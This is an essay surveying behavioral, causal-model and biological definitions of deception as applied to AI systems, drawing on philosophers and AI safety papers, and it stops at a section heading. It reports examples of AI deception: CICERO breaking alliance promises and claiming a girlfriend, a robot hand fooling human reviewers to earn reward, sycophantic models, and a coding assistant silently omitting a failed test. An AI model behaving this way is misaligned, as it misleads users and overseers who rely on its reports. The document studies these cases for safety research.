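# Behavioral and Causal-Model Definitions of Deception in AI Safety Research

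## The standard definition of deception and the two minds it mentions

Deception is, roughly, intentionally causing someone to believe something false. AI safety researchers study it because an AI system that misleads people could assist fraud or political manipulation, or escape its developers' control. Before they can look for deception in a machine, they have to decide what would count as deception. The ordinary notion is hard to apply because it depends on what the deceiver believes and intends. Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. Behavioral definitions ascribe no belief-like or desire-like inner states to the deceiver. Causal-model definitions keep the words "belief" and "intention" but tie each to a test of what an agent does and what it would do if circumstances were different. Both start from a definition that philosophers developed for humans.

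### The packed bag

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats an example from Immanuel Kant. A householder who wants to catch a thief packs a suitcase by an open window, as if for a holiday, then stays home. The thief, who has been watching, concludes that the house will be empty that night and breaks in.

In his book *Lying and Deception* (2010) the philosopher Thomas Carson defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that one does not oneself believe to be true. This is the standard definition. With S for the deceiver, T for the target and φ for the proposition at stake, S deceives T about φ when

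1. S intentionally causes T to believe φ,
2. φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

In the burglary example, φ is "the house will be empty tonight". Whether φ is false depends on the house, but the other conditions depend on the minds of the householder and the thief. The householder must intend the thief to believe φ and must not believe it herself. The thief must come to believe φ. If he sees the suitcase, suspects a trap and goes home, she has tried to deceive him but has not done so, because "deceive", like "cure", is a success verb.

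Carson's condition 3 requires only that S not believe φ, which is slightly weaker than the traditional requirement that S know or believe that φ is false. Mahon illustrates the difference with Michael, who has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, when the bridge is in fact dangerous. Michael has deceived Gertrude on Carson's wording but not on the traditional one. The difference matters for machines because something with no beliefs automatically meets Carson's condition. Whether it deceives then depends on whether it can have intentions.

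Philosophers still disagree about which borderline cases count as deception. Carson has a version of the definition that also covers keeping someone in a false belief they would otherwise have lost. It is more doubtful whether S deceives T by removing a true belief or preventing one. For example, hiding the newspaper page that reports an earthquake leaves the reader ignorant rather than mistaken. Mahon argued in 2007 that S must also work through evidence, so that someone who makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on his brain does not deceive him, while someone who writes a fraudulent book on the subject does. In his review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon softened this position and allowed that the surgical case should at least be considered. All these amendments keep both minds in the definition. The target can be anything that can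 have beliefs, possibly including dogs, chimpanzees and infants.

### Lying, and getting it wrong

A person can lie without deceiving and deceive without lying, though people often use the two words interchangeably. On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that the person believe it. The householder with the suitcase made no statement, so he did not lie. One can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. For example, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that her former boyfriend has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she also went out with him last night.

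A lie can fail to deceive. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery. The prisoner has lied, but he has caused no false belief about where his comrade is. Carson thinks that some liars do not even try to deceive. His example is a witness to a murder who testifies that he did not see the defendant do it, because he fears that the defendant will have him killed. The witness does not need anyone to believe his testimony. Whether this is really a lie without deceptive intent remains contested. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson argues that all reasonable definitions of lying require the liar to make a statement that she believes to be false, or at least does not believe to be true.

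We can find out whether S lied by examining what S said and what was in S's mind, but to find out whether S deceived T, we also have to examine T.

The standard definition also separates deception from honest error, and it needs both conditions on S's mind to do so. Two examples from *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), a short paper that restates Carson's definition mathematically, show why. In the first, a tennis umpire whose observation of the ball is 99% accurate sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. He intends the player to believe the call, and the player's belief is false, but the definition doesn't count this as deception because the umpire believes the call too. In the second, one submarine honestly sends another the position of a minefield, and noise garbles the message. The sender doesn't share the resulting false belief, but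 this isn't deception either, because the sender never intended to cause that belief. Some philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, accept the idea of unintentional deception. Many others use "mislead" to cover both intentional and unintentional cases.

### The deceiver's mind as an obstacle

Now suppose the deceiver is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind a chatbot, which is trained on a large body of text to produce more text. It tells a user that a dangerous bridge is safe. Did it intend the user to believe that, and did it believe so itself? Researchers disagree about whether these questions have answers.

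*Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann) sorts the arguments for and against ascribing beliefs and desires to LLMs by tradition. Some philosophers hold that talk of belief and desire gives the best explanation of what LLMs do, and that this is reason enough to ascribe the attitudes. Others reply that the models fail in ways that are hard to square with their believing anything, that they merely repeat patterns from their training text, or that they play a character, in which case any beliefs belong to the character. There is also evidence from inside the models. Researchers feed a model true and false statements, record the numbers that its intermediate layers compute, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers alone which statements were true. If the probe is accurate, the representation it detects is a candidate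 for belief. On one proposal, it counts as belief only if the model's representations of truth also cohere with one another, look alike across many subjects, and affect the model's output.

Safety researchers had a practical reason not to wait for this dispute to end. Christian Tarsney writes, in a passage Thormann quotes with approval, that a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by behavior to avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds. Park and colleagues instead look for systematic patterns that produce false beliefs.

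Thormann uses an example to show the problem with leaving S's beliefs out of the definition. It is Monday, but Mary's phone shows the wrong day and she believes it is Tuesday. John mocks her for saying so. To stop the mockery, she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday. Mary has caused a false belief that serves her goal, but she has not deceived John, because she believed it herself. A definition that leaves out S's beliefs would count her as a deceiver unless it excluded her case in some other way.

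The repair also covers only the deceiver's mind. Thormann calls a definition behavioral when it makes no reference to belief-like or desire-like states of the deceiving AI, so a behavioral definition can still refer to the target's beliefs. On Tarsney's definition, for instance, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think.

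### What a belief is supposed to be

Leaving the target's beliefs alone may not be as harmless as it seems. The target is usually human, and humans surely seem to have beliefs, but philosophers of mind disagree about what having a belief amounts to, and a few deny that anyone has them. We can use the thief as a test case by asking what makes it true that he believes the house is empty.

Realists about belief hold that beliefs exist and that people can be right or wrong about what someone believes. In the most familiar realist view, the thief has a representation in his head, something like a stored sentence or map, with the content "the house will be empty", and he uses it to reason and plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept most of this.

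Functionalists define a belief by its causal role. A hard drive can be magnetic or optical, so long as it stores and returns data in the right way. Likewise, the thief's belief is whatever state in him typically arises from things like seeing a packed suitcase and, combined with a desire to steal silver, leads to a break-in. A Martian with a very different physical makeup could have the same belief.

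Dispositionalists hold that believing φ is just being disposed to act as though φ were true. A burglar who believes a house is empty is disposed to force the window, tell an accomplice that the house is empty, and show surprise when a light goes on. The standard objection is that a belief does not determine behavior on its own. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think umbrellas help. People can also hide their beliefs, as a Muscovite in 1937 might if they thought Stalin's purges were wrong. Liberal dispositionalists respond by also counting private dispositions, such as a tendency to feel surprise or to say φ silently to oneself, and they no longer try to reduce belief to outward behavior.

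Interpretationists hold that someone has a belief when ascribing it best explains or predicts what they do. Daniel Dennett describes a "stance" in which one treats a thing as having beliefs and desires, assumes that it acts rationally on them, and sees whether its behavior falls into a pattern that one would miss by considering only its physics or engineering. On his view, having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in such a pattern, so he accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have them. He and Donald Davidson also accept that two incompatible ascriptions may fit someone's behavior equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

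These positions overlap. An interpretationist or someone who believes in stored representations can also be a functionalist, and dispositionalism is roughly functionalism without the causes of belief. Ward and colleagues call their account of belief "functional", meaning that it depends on what an agent does and would do. This makes it closer to dispositionalism than to philosophers' functionalism, which allows a belief to have causes and effects among other inner states.

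Eliminativists hold that beliefs, as common sense conceives them, do not exist. Churchland (1981) gives the classic argument in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, starting from the claim that common-sense psychology is a theory. People explain one another's behavior with rough laws, such as that if someone wants p, believes that q would bring about p, and is able to bring about q, then they will bring about q, barring conflicting desires or a preferred strategy. The word "belief" gets its meaning from its place in such laws, as theoretical terms do elsewhere. Theories can be false, and Churchland thinks this one probably is, because it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness, or how infants learn before they have language, and has barely improved since the ancient Greeks. It also shows no sign of becoming integrated with neuroscience, which has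 already begun to explain perception and movement in terms that fit the rest of science. Churchland expects a finished neuroscience to replace it. Scientists would then reject beliefs as they rejected phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

Churchland admits that the argument doesn't fully support that forecast, and that the facts require only that people take elimination seriously as a possibility. He also grants that common-sense psychology succeeds in everyday life, which counts against elimination. The householder, for example, predicted the thief rather well. Functionalists add that beliefs are states with an abstract causal role, so no discovery about neurons could eliminate them. Churchland replies with a parody in which an alchemist defends alchemy against modern chemistry. The alchemist protests that being "ensouled by mercury" is simply a functional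 state that disposes a substance to shine, to melt when heated, and so on, and that alchemy was therefore basically right. A defense that works equally well for alchemy is a poor reason for confidence in beliefs. The parody challenges anyone who hopes to secure belief just by redefining it in terms of what agents do, though it doesn't show that beliefs are like the alchemists' spirits.

### Believing and accepting

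A defense lawyer may argue from the premise that her client was at home on the night of the crime, while privately thinking he was out. She accepts the premise without believing it. In the classic description, which Soter takes up in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, accepting a proposition means taking it as a premise in practical deliberation and action. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) contrasts a passive feeling of belief with an active policy of acceptance, and raises the question of which one a jury's verdict ought to declare. According to Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, acceptance is more than supposition or pretence, and it varies with context. The lawyer can reasonably accept in court what she would not accept when deciding whether to lend her client money. A person can also believe something without accepting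 it. For example, she may believe that a ladder is stable but decline to treat the matter as settled until she has tested it, because so much depends on it.

Ward and colleagues equate belief with acceptance, and they take an agent to accept φ if it acts as though it were certain that φ is true. Their formal test also compares this behavior with what the agent would have done had it known φ to be false. They argue that acceptance is what matters for agents with incentives to influence each other's behavior. Their version is weaker than the philosophers' because it requires only the right behavior, not a decision to adopt φ as a premise. It is enough for the householder's purpose. Suppose the thief thinks the house is only probably empty but breaks in exactly as he would if he were certain. He has accepted that it is empty, and she has caught him. It is harder to say whether he believed it,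 and so whether she deceived him by the standard definition.

Churchland's thesis applies beyond this borderline case to every human being, including the people an AI system might mislead. If it is true, then strictly speaking no thief has ever believed that a house was empty, though the suitcase still stands by the window and the thief still climbs in. An eliminativist can explain the link between the suitcase and the break-in in more than one way. But the standard definition and the behavioral ones that keep its target face the same question of whether a definition that requires a false belief still applies to anything if there are no beliefs.

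## Deception as a systematic pattern that produces false beliefs

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey published in the journal *Patterns* the following year, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others, as a means to some outcome other than the truth. This definition keeps the target's false belief but replaces the deceiver's beliefs and intentions with something researchers can observe. Park, Goldstein and colleagues argue in an appendix that some AI systems may well have beliefs and goals, but the definition doesn't require them. They write that managing risk depends on whether a machine shows patterns of behavior that people would call deceptive in a human.

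### The three clauses

The word "systematic" excludes the accidental false beliefs that every source of information causes. Suppose a tennis umpire calls 1,000 close balls and gets ten wrong. If five of the errors favor each player, they show only the limits of his eyesight. If all ten favor the home player, there is a pattern, and we would ask what he gains from it. Park and colleagues reason in the same way about machines. They think anyone who reads their many examples will find it hard to attribute every false belief to coincidence. But they set no threshold for how regular a pattern has to be, so people can reasonably disagree about whether, say, three broken promises are enough. Because the definition requires a pattern, nobody can tell from a single statement whether a machine is deceptive without knowing what it usually does.

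This definition keeps the phrase "false beliefs in others" from the standard definition. To apply it, researchers have to judge that a belief is false and establish that the target holds it. They often skip the second step, recording a false output and assuming that a reader would believe it.

The clause about outcomes replaces a requirement of intention, as a simulated robot hand illustrates. Researchers at OpenAI trained the hand to grasp a ball by having people watch pairs of attempts from one camera angle and choose the better one. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the reviewers' approval reinforced this behavior. The system had no explicit awareness of a reviewer, but all three clauses still apply because the behavior recurred, reviewers falsely believed that the hand had grasped the ball, and the hand was rewarded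 as a result.

Park and colleagues word the last clause in more than one way. They sometimes describe the false beliefs as a means to the other outcome, and sometimes describe the pattern as merely a result of optimizing for something other than truth. Both descriptions fit the robot hand, but in other cases only one does.

### CICERO's promises

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which players try to conquer the map by making and breaking alliances. Meta's AI system CICERO plays it at the level of human experts and negotiates with other players in writing. Its developers trained it on a "truthful" subset of their data, and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. They described the result as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and disagreed with this description.

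In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to support England against any such invasion. Once England trusted the promise, CICERO told Germany that the attack could begin. England falsely believed that France would defend it in the North Sea, and the mistake helped CICERO, which finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. CICERO also agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. On another occasion, a breakdown took CICERO offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

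CICERO's broken promises are better evidence of a pattern than its claim to have a girlfriend, which appears only once. But the broken promises come from selected exchanges, and a definition based on regularity requires knowing how often they occur. Park and colleagues do not say what share of its promises CICERO broke, or how that compares with human players in Diplomacy, where betrayal is normal.

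Park and colleagues stress the North Sea case because CICERO had planned the attack before it made the promise, which rules out a change of mind. The planning is a good reason to call the promise dishonest, but their definition does not require it. An ally that sincerely promises peace every time, and attacks whenever an opening appears, also regularly produces false beliefs to its own advantage. By singling out the premeditated case, Park and colleagues rely on the ordinary notion of intention that they had set aside.

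### Flattery and common mistakes

They admit that other cases are "more complex", since a system may not "know" that it is causing false beliefs. One of these is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models a short biography of a user and a political question. The models tended to voice the opinion expected of someone with that background, such as support for gun control when the biography suggested a Democrat.

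There is a pattern here, but it is less clear what the false belief is. Support for gun control isn't false in the way that France's promise was. Perhaps a user would wrongly believe that the model says the same to Republicans, but the users in the experiment existed only as biographies, so no one formed a false belief. It is also unclear what outcome sycophancy serves. In these experiments, larger models were more sycophantic, but more reinforcement learning did not make models more so, which counts against the idea that models flatter people because people reward them for it. Park and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be a sophisticated kind of imitation.

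Park and colleagues count imitation as deceptive when it spreads common errors. A language model trained to continue human text will pick up what people often say, including misconceptions such as that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. In one test, models also gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described them as very uneducated. Park and colleagues argue that an honest inquirer aims at accuracy, whereas these models were optimized to predict how a text continues. In reply to the objection that models also learn to say true things by imitation, they say their concern is with cases where imitation reliably leads away from the truth.

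Whether imitation counts as deception depends on which of the two wordings of the last clause is used. It counts if the pattern only has to result from pursuing something other than truth, but not if the false beliefs themselves have to serve that pursuit. The robot hand got its reward because the reviewers were mistaken about the ball, but no one's mistake about knuckles helps a model predict text. The model would have learned the same sentence even if no reader had ever believed it.

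*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) loosens the definition further by dropping the clause about outcomes, so that any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs is deceptive. This includes hallucinations such as citations to papers that do not exist, although Park and colleagues had distinguished confabulation from the learned deception they were studying. The paper separates out strategic deception, which requires evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose its output on that basis. In a hypothetical example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce the same words because it is filling a gap with plausible text, because training rewarded agreeing with the user, or because it is trying to keep the user engaged.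 Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that 58% test for non-strategic deception.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts the original definition as a way to classify risks, noting that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers. But it finds the definition too coarse to explain why a model misled anyone.

### What the listener would endorse

Defining deception as producing false beliefs requires someone to decide which beliefs are false, which is easy for a broken promise in a board game but hard for the merits of a political candidate. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) does not want developers or regulators to decide this for everyone else. He therefore compares the listener's beliefs about a question with those she would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", where she has seen all the relevant information available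 to humanity and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs away from what she would endorse in those conditions. They are only semi-ideal because nothing guarantees that she reasons well or draws the right conclusion. Tarsney wants it to be feasible to put real people in roughly this position and see what they end up believing.

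Suppose Gertrude thinks a bridge is 50% likely to be safe, but would settle on 60% after reading every published inspection report. She starts 10 points away from that informed estimate. If a chatbot's statement lowers her estimate to 40%, the statement is deceptive because it leaves her 20 points away. If it raises her estimate to 65%, it is not deceptive, because she is then only 5 points away. If it raises her estimate to 90%, it is deceptive because she is then 30 points away. This assumes that such statements typically have these effects. Whether the bridge is actually safe doesn't matter. For questions with more than two answers, Tarsney suggests using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

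This approach covers true statements that mislead. For example, a politician may say that "some people" might pay higher taxes under a plan that raises everyone's taxes, or a news channel may repeatedly report true stories about crimes by a single group. The approach also covers well-meant concealment. An AI might hide evidence about vaccine side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Its reassurances are deceptive if seeing the evidence would make those people less confident, even though the conclusion is sound.

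The approach works less well when only the deceiver knows the truth. CICERO made its agreement with Germany in private messages, so the player in charge of England might still trust France even with all the public information and a week to think about it. If so, the promise about the North Sea moved England's beliefs toward what that player would have endorsed, and the clearest lie in the CICERO transcripts is not deceptive on a strict reading. Also showing the listener whatever the speaker has on record could fix this, but then someone has to examine the speaker.

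Applying the definition directly would also be laborious. Evaluators would have to compare many people's beliefs on many questions before they saw the AI's output, after they saw it, and after long informed reflection. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of human hours for even one model. He proposes training other AI systems to flag misleading statements and supply the missing context.

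### False beliefs that serve a goal

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) sets conditions for a system to be capable of deception. In the wording Thormann quotes, the system must be able to behave in a way that causes false beliefs or keeps others from acquiring true ones, and this behavior must occur because the false beliefs are conducive to the system's goals. Dung counts a system as having a goal if ascribing the goal helps explain or predict what the system does, even if nothing inside the system represents the goal and uses it to select actions.

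The word "because" removes the ambiguity about imitation. The robot hand hovers in front of the ball because reviewers mistook hovering for grasping, so it meets the condition. The model that repeats the myth about knuckles does not, since its readers' mistake is not the reason it repeats the myth.

Once a system meets the condition, Dung locates it in a space with five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Skillfulness is how likely the system is to succeed in deceiving, explicitness is whether it has explicit internal representations, and situational awareness is how much information it has about its circumstances. The robot hand would score near the bottom for situational awareness, though it was skillful enough from one camera angle. CICERO, which told England one thing and Germany another, would score higher. A system's position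 in this space is its "deception profile". Dung thus treats as matters of degree the differences that others include in the definition of deception.

### Honest mistakes

The error condition requires a definition to distinguish deception from mere error, and AI researchers often take it for granted. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives misleading someone by accident as an example of causing a false belief without deceiving. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which warns researchers against unduly mentalistic language, goes further, holding that a deceiver must privately maintain an accurate representation of the facts.

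In a 2026 draft, Thormann argues that the definitions of Tarsney and Dung violate the error condition if one extends them to deception in general. (An earlier abstract that Thormann signed as Berger makes the same objection.) In the Mary example, Mary's phone shows Tuesday on a Monday, and she believes it and shows it to John so that he will stop mocking her. She meets Tarsney's condition because John would endorse Monday with the relevant information, so she has moved him away from his semi-ideal belief. She showed him the phone because his coming to believe that it was Tuesday would spare her the mockery, which is enough for Dung's condition.

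A defender of Dung might insist that behavior is deceptive only if the falsity of the belief helps explain it. This condition would exclude Mary's behavior, since she would have shown John the phone just as readily if it really had been Tuesday. But it would also exclude many lies. For example, a suspect who was out on the night of a murder says that he was at home, and he would have said the same, for the same reason, if he had been at home.

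Park and colleagues have a better defense against this case, since showing someone a phone once is not systematic. But if the phone is always a day ahead and Mary shows it whenever anyone corrects her, she regularly misleads people to her own benefit while still believing everything she tells them.

Thormann's machine example concerns the seahorse emoji. There isn't one in Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, but suppose that people in several internet forums claim there is. An LLM trained on their posts represents the claim as true, just as it represents as true that Paris is the capital of France. When a user asks whether the emoji exists, the model answers that it does. She asks for a source, and the model links to one of the forum posts, which convinces her. Although the model told her what it represents as true, its answer is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, because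 she would not endorse this belief if she had all the information. The answer also satisfies Dung's condition if we add that the model has the goal of pleasing users and that convincing them with sources serves this goal.

On Park and colleagues' account, this is a model imitating a common error, and they would presumably accept the verdict. But the case matters for one remedy they recommend, "AI lie detectors" that compare a model's output with its internal representation of the truth. Such a detector could catch a model that repeats the myth about knuckles while representing it as false. It would not flag the seahorse answer, so developers would have to correct what the model had learned.

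Thormann does not present these cases as refutations. Tarsney set out to define deceptive statements, Dung set out to define a minimal capacity for deception, and neither claimed to have defined deception as such. Thormann thinks such a definition needs a clause about what the deceiver takes to be true.

### Beliefs that a thermostat can have

The obvious clause would bring back the dispute about whether LLMs have beliefs. Thormann instead uses states that guide behavior as beliefs and desires do but that require no consciousness and no mind. These are generalized beliefs and desires, or g-beliefs and g-desires. A system's states qualify if and only if they meet two conditions:

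1. Together, a g-belief that p and a g-desire that q have the function of producing behavior that, if p is true, tends to bring q about.
2. The two can vary separately. Whenever the system can combine a g-belief that p with a g-desire that q, it can also combine the same g-desire with a sufficiently different g-belief, and the same g-belief with a sufficiently different g-desire. Each of these changes functions to cause different behavior.

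A state's function depends on its history. A state has the function of doing something if its designer intended it to do that, or if it survived training or natural selection because it did that. A state can fail to perform its function, so g-beliefs can be false.

A thermostat meets both conditions. If its target is 20 degrees and it measures 17, it turns the heating on, which tends to bring the room to 20 if the room really is at 17. It would turn the heating off if it measured 22 with the same target, or if it measured 17 with a target of 15. A reading of 18 with the target still at 20 would change nothing, hence the phrase "sufficiently different". The thermostat therefore g-believes that the room is at 17 degrees and g-desires that it be at 20, though it can have no such attitudes about anything except temperature. If the sensor is faulty and the room is actually at 25, the thermostat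 has a false g-belief and overheats the room.

A table doesn't qualify. Its designer gave it four legs so that people could sit at it, which might satisfy the first condition under a broad definition of behavior, but the table can't remove a leg to keep people away. An animal's alarm call doesn't qualify either if the same stimulus always triggers the same response, because then the information that a predator is near can't be distinguished from the instruction to flee.

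Thormann then rebuilds the traditional definition from these parts. S strategically deceives T about φ if and only if

1. S's behavior causes T to g-believe φ, which is false, or prevents T from coming to g-believe that φ is false,
2. S g-believes that φ is false, and
3. S behaves this way because S g-desires this effect on T and g-believes that the behavior will produce it.

When T is human, T's ordinary beliefs can be used in place of g-beliefs. Condition 2 is stricter than Carson's requirement, so Michael, who had no opinion about whether the bridge was safe, is not a strategic deceiver.

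Mary and the seahorse model fail condition 2. An LLM that invents a citation fails condition 3 if it has no g-desire that the user believe anything in particular. So does an LLM that flatters users by reflex because it got bad ratings for disagreeing during training. The thermostat cannot deceive anyone strategically, since it has no g-beliefs about what others believe. A game-playing AI could qualify even with a very narrow repertoire, if training has given it states that track whether a certain move will make its opponent believe φ, and it makes that move exactly when the opponent's believing φ would improve the AI's chances of winning. CICERO behaves like such an AI, but the transcripts are not enough to tell whether it contained such states. CICERO, the easiest case for Park and colleagues, is therefore undecided on Thormann's definition.

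The main drawback of the repair is that researchers now have to find the states. Thormann grants that evidence from inside LLMs does not yet show that a model's representations of truth and of other people's beliefs cause deceptive output in the required way. The advantage is that the definition picks out systems that can tailor a falsehood to the person they are talking to. It would be a huge coincidence if a system did this flexibly and reliably without states selected for the purpose. Thormann also expects the definition to raise fewer false alarms about dangerous persuasion than Tarsney's. This is plausible for fraud, or for an AI trying to escape its developers' control. The definition is less helpful for the myth about knuckles, which misleads readers just as badly when there is no strategy behind it.

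The definition may also still be behavioral, because Thormann allows an interpretationist version, on which a system has g-beliefs and g-desires if ascribing them best explains what is observed. An interpretationist could then ascribe them from behavior alone. Thormann replies that such ascriptions are warranted only where a purely behavioral explanation does worse, so strategic deception would still be a narrower and more complex class of behavior than the ones Tarsney and Dung describe.

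### When a machine is mistaken

Dung already concedes part of the objection. According to Thormann, he agrees that in systems that have beliefs, those beliefs matter more to deception than whether a false belief serves the system's goals. Mary has beliefs, so he can say that they determine whether she is deceiving. He is also unlikely to reply that a machine's internal workings are irrelevant, because Berger and Dung (2026) argue in their draft *Mask or Mind?* that it matters for AI risk whether an LLM is a deceptive agent or only plays the part of one.

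Dung's likely reply about the seahorse model depends on whether its representations of truth are beliefs or merely g-beliefs. If they are beliefs, his concession about Mary also applies to the model. If they are merely g-beliefs, he can ask why they should excuse anything. Suppose the thermostat with the faulty sensor displays 17 degrees, and someone in the next room reads the display remotely and believes it. The display matches the thermostat's g-belief, just as what Mary told John matched her belief, but we would call the thermostat broken rather than honest. If a g-belief is not enough to make a thermostat honest, it may also not be enough to show that an LLM has made an honest mistake. Dung could then treat the difference between the seahorse model and a calculating liar as a difference in their deception profiles.

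Thormann could reply that a system can fail to be honest without being strategically deceptive. In the draft, Thormann even allows that the seahorse answer may be deceptive in some minimal sense, and admits that the definition would not suit a machine with genuine beliefs and intentions. The remaining support for the definition is an intuition that, in a machine without genuine beliefs and intentions, g-beliefs matter more to strategic deception than goals do. Someone who shares this intuition about the LLM but not about the thermostat has to explain what the LLM has that the thermostat lacks, and researchers adopted behavioral definitions to avoid that question.

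## Deception as a signal that misleads and benefits its sender

Biologists had to consider whether deception requires intentions before AI researchers did, because many animals that seem to deceive are unlikely to have intentions. Male *Photinus* fireflies flash as they fly, and when a *Photinus* female on the ground flashes back, the male comes down to mate. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, can imitate her answer and eat the males that come down to them.

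The standard definition of deception does not cover the *Photuris* female, because it would require her to intend that the male believe something. Biologists instead use the term "functional deception" for behavior that works like deception, whatever mental states lie behind it. They call the deceiver the sender (or signaler) and the target the receiver.

### Registering and responding

Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, give the conditions that AI researchers later borrowed. Deception occurs when

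1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaler,
2. the receiver's response (a) benefits the signaler and (b) is appropriate if Y means X, and
3. X is not the case.

In the firefly example, Y is the answering flash and X is the presence of a *Photinus* female. Flying down is appropriate for the male if the flash means that a *Photinus* female is there, and it benefits the *Photuris* female that sent the flash because she eats him.

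Without clause (a), this is a definition that Mitchell proposed in 1986. Mitchell noticed that the 1986 definition doesn't separate deception from error. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the alarm would count as deceptive under it. Searcy and Nowicki added the benefit requirement to exclude such cases. Mitchell was uneasy about the notion of benefit, because what people call good for an animal is often just what they believe is good for it. Searcy and Nowicki reply that biologists have a stricter measure, by which an action benefits an animal if it increases the animal's genetic representation in later generations.

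The male firefly only has to detect a flash and fly toward it. Searcy and Nowicki call mental states "largely irrelevant" to their question, since a false alarm has the same harms and benefits whether or not the animals can form intentions and beliefs. The biologists' conditions therefore don't even require the target to hold a false belief, which Park and colleagues do require.

But the second condition still contains the words "means" and "appropriate". A flash that means something has content that can be false, and calling a response appropriate means judging it by some standard. Searcy and Nowicki define both words in terms of things a field biologist can study. A signal means X to its receivers if signalers usually produce it when X is true and receivers respond in a way that benefits them when X is true. An alarm call means that a predator is near because callers usually give it when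 one is near and receivers respond by fleeing, which benefits them in that situation.

This doesn't quite settle what a signal means. A forum post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, describes someone who says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. A child might conclude that the word means a dog and the speaker sometimes lies, or that it means "probably a dog, possibly a tree", in which case the speaker has said nothing false. Likewise, the flash could mean "*Photinus* female" or "*Photinus* female or something that eats males", and the correlations are the same either way. *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2019) argues that signals at evolutionary equilibrium should be reliable on average, so that receivers do better overall by responding to them than by ignoring them. This explains why males keep responding to the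 flash, but not which of the two meanings is correct.

The standard for an appropriate response is also less obvious when the receiver is a person. A male firefly's response is appropriate if it helps him reproduce, but we would not judge a user's response to a chatbot that way. If we judge it by whether it serves her aims, we have to say what she wants, and desires are no easier to define than beliefs.

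### Reward in place of fitness

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, applies these conditions to an AI signaler and a human receiver. It changes only the first, adding that what the receiver registers "may include the withholding of a signal". Searcy and Nowicki had left withholding out because most of the signaling they study is between rivals or potential mates, who have no reason to expect cooperation. They doubted that silence deceives even with food calls, because if an animal calls only when it finds more food than it can eat, its silence over a small find breaks no convention. Kenton and colleagues reply that people do want an aligned AI to cooperate. Suppose a coding assistant normally reports failed tests but says nothing about one of them, and the user approves the code. Her approval would be appropriate if silence meant that the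 tests had passed.

They keep the wording of the other conditions but have to reinterpret "benefit", since a language model has no offspring. They suggest that a response benefits the model if it lowers the loss or raises the reward that the model was trained on. Alternatively, researchers could define benefit by the goal the model has actually learned, which may differ from the one its designers specified and could be inferred from its behavior in unfamiliar situations. White lies count as deception, because no condition requires harm to the receiver.

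Kenton and colleagues think a sender's benefit is easier to measure in AI than in biology, where fitness is hard to measure. Developers choose the training objective and can check whether a human's response improves the model's score. Distinguishing deception from error also has practical value, because errors have too many causes for anyone to eliminate them all, but developers might prevent deception by changing what the model gains from.

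The simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball fits these conditions well. Reviewers saw a picture and approved it, which was appropriate if the picture meant that the hand had grasped the ball. Their approval was the hand's reward. After training, though, a model usually receives no reward. To identify a benefit, researchers then have to ask what reward the model would have received or infer a learned goal from its behavior, and inferring a goal is close to ascribing a desire.

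The benefit clause also excludes errors only when they don't benefit the sender. Mary trusted her phone, which wrongly showed that it was Tuesday, and she showed it to John. He registers the display and stops mocking her, which benefits her and is appropriate if the display means that it is Tuesday. This meets every condition, so her honest mistake counts as deception because it happened to benefit her.

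### The receiver's belief returns

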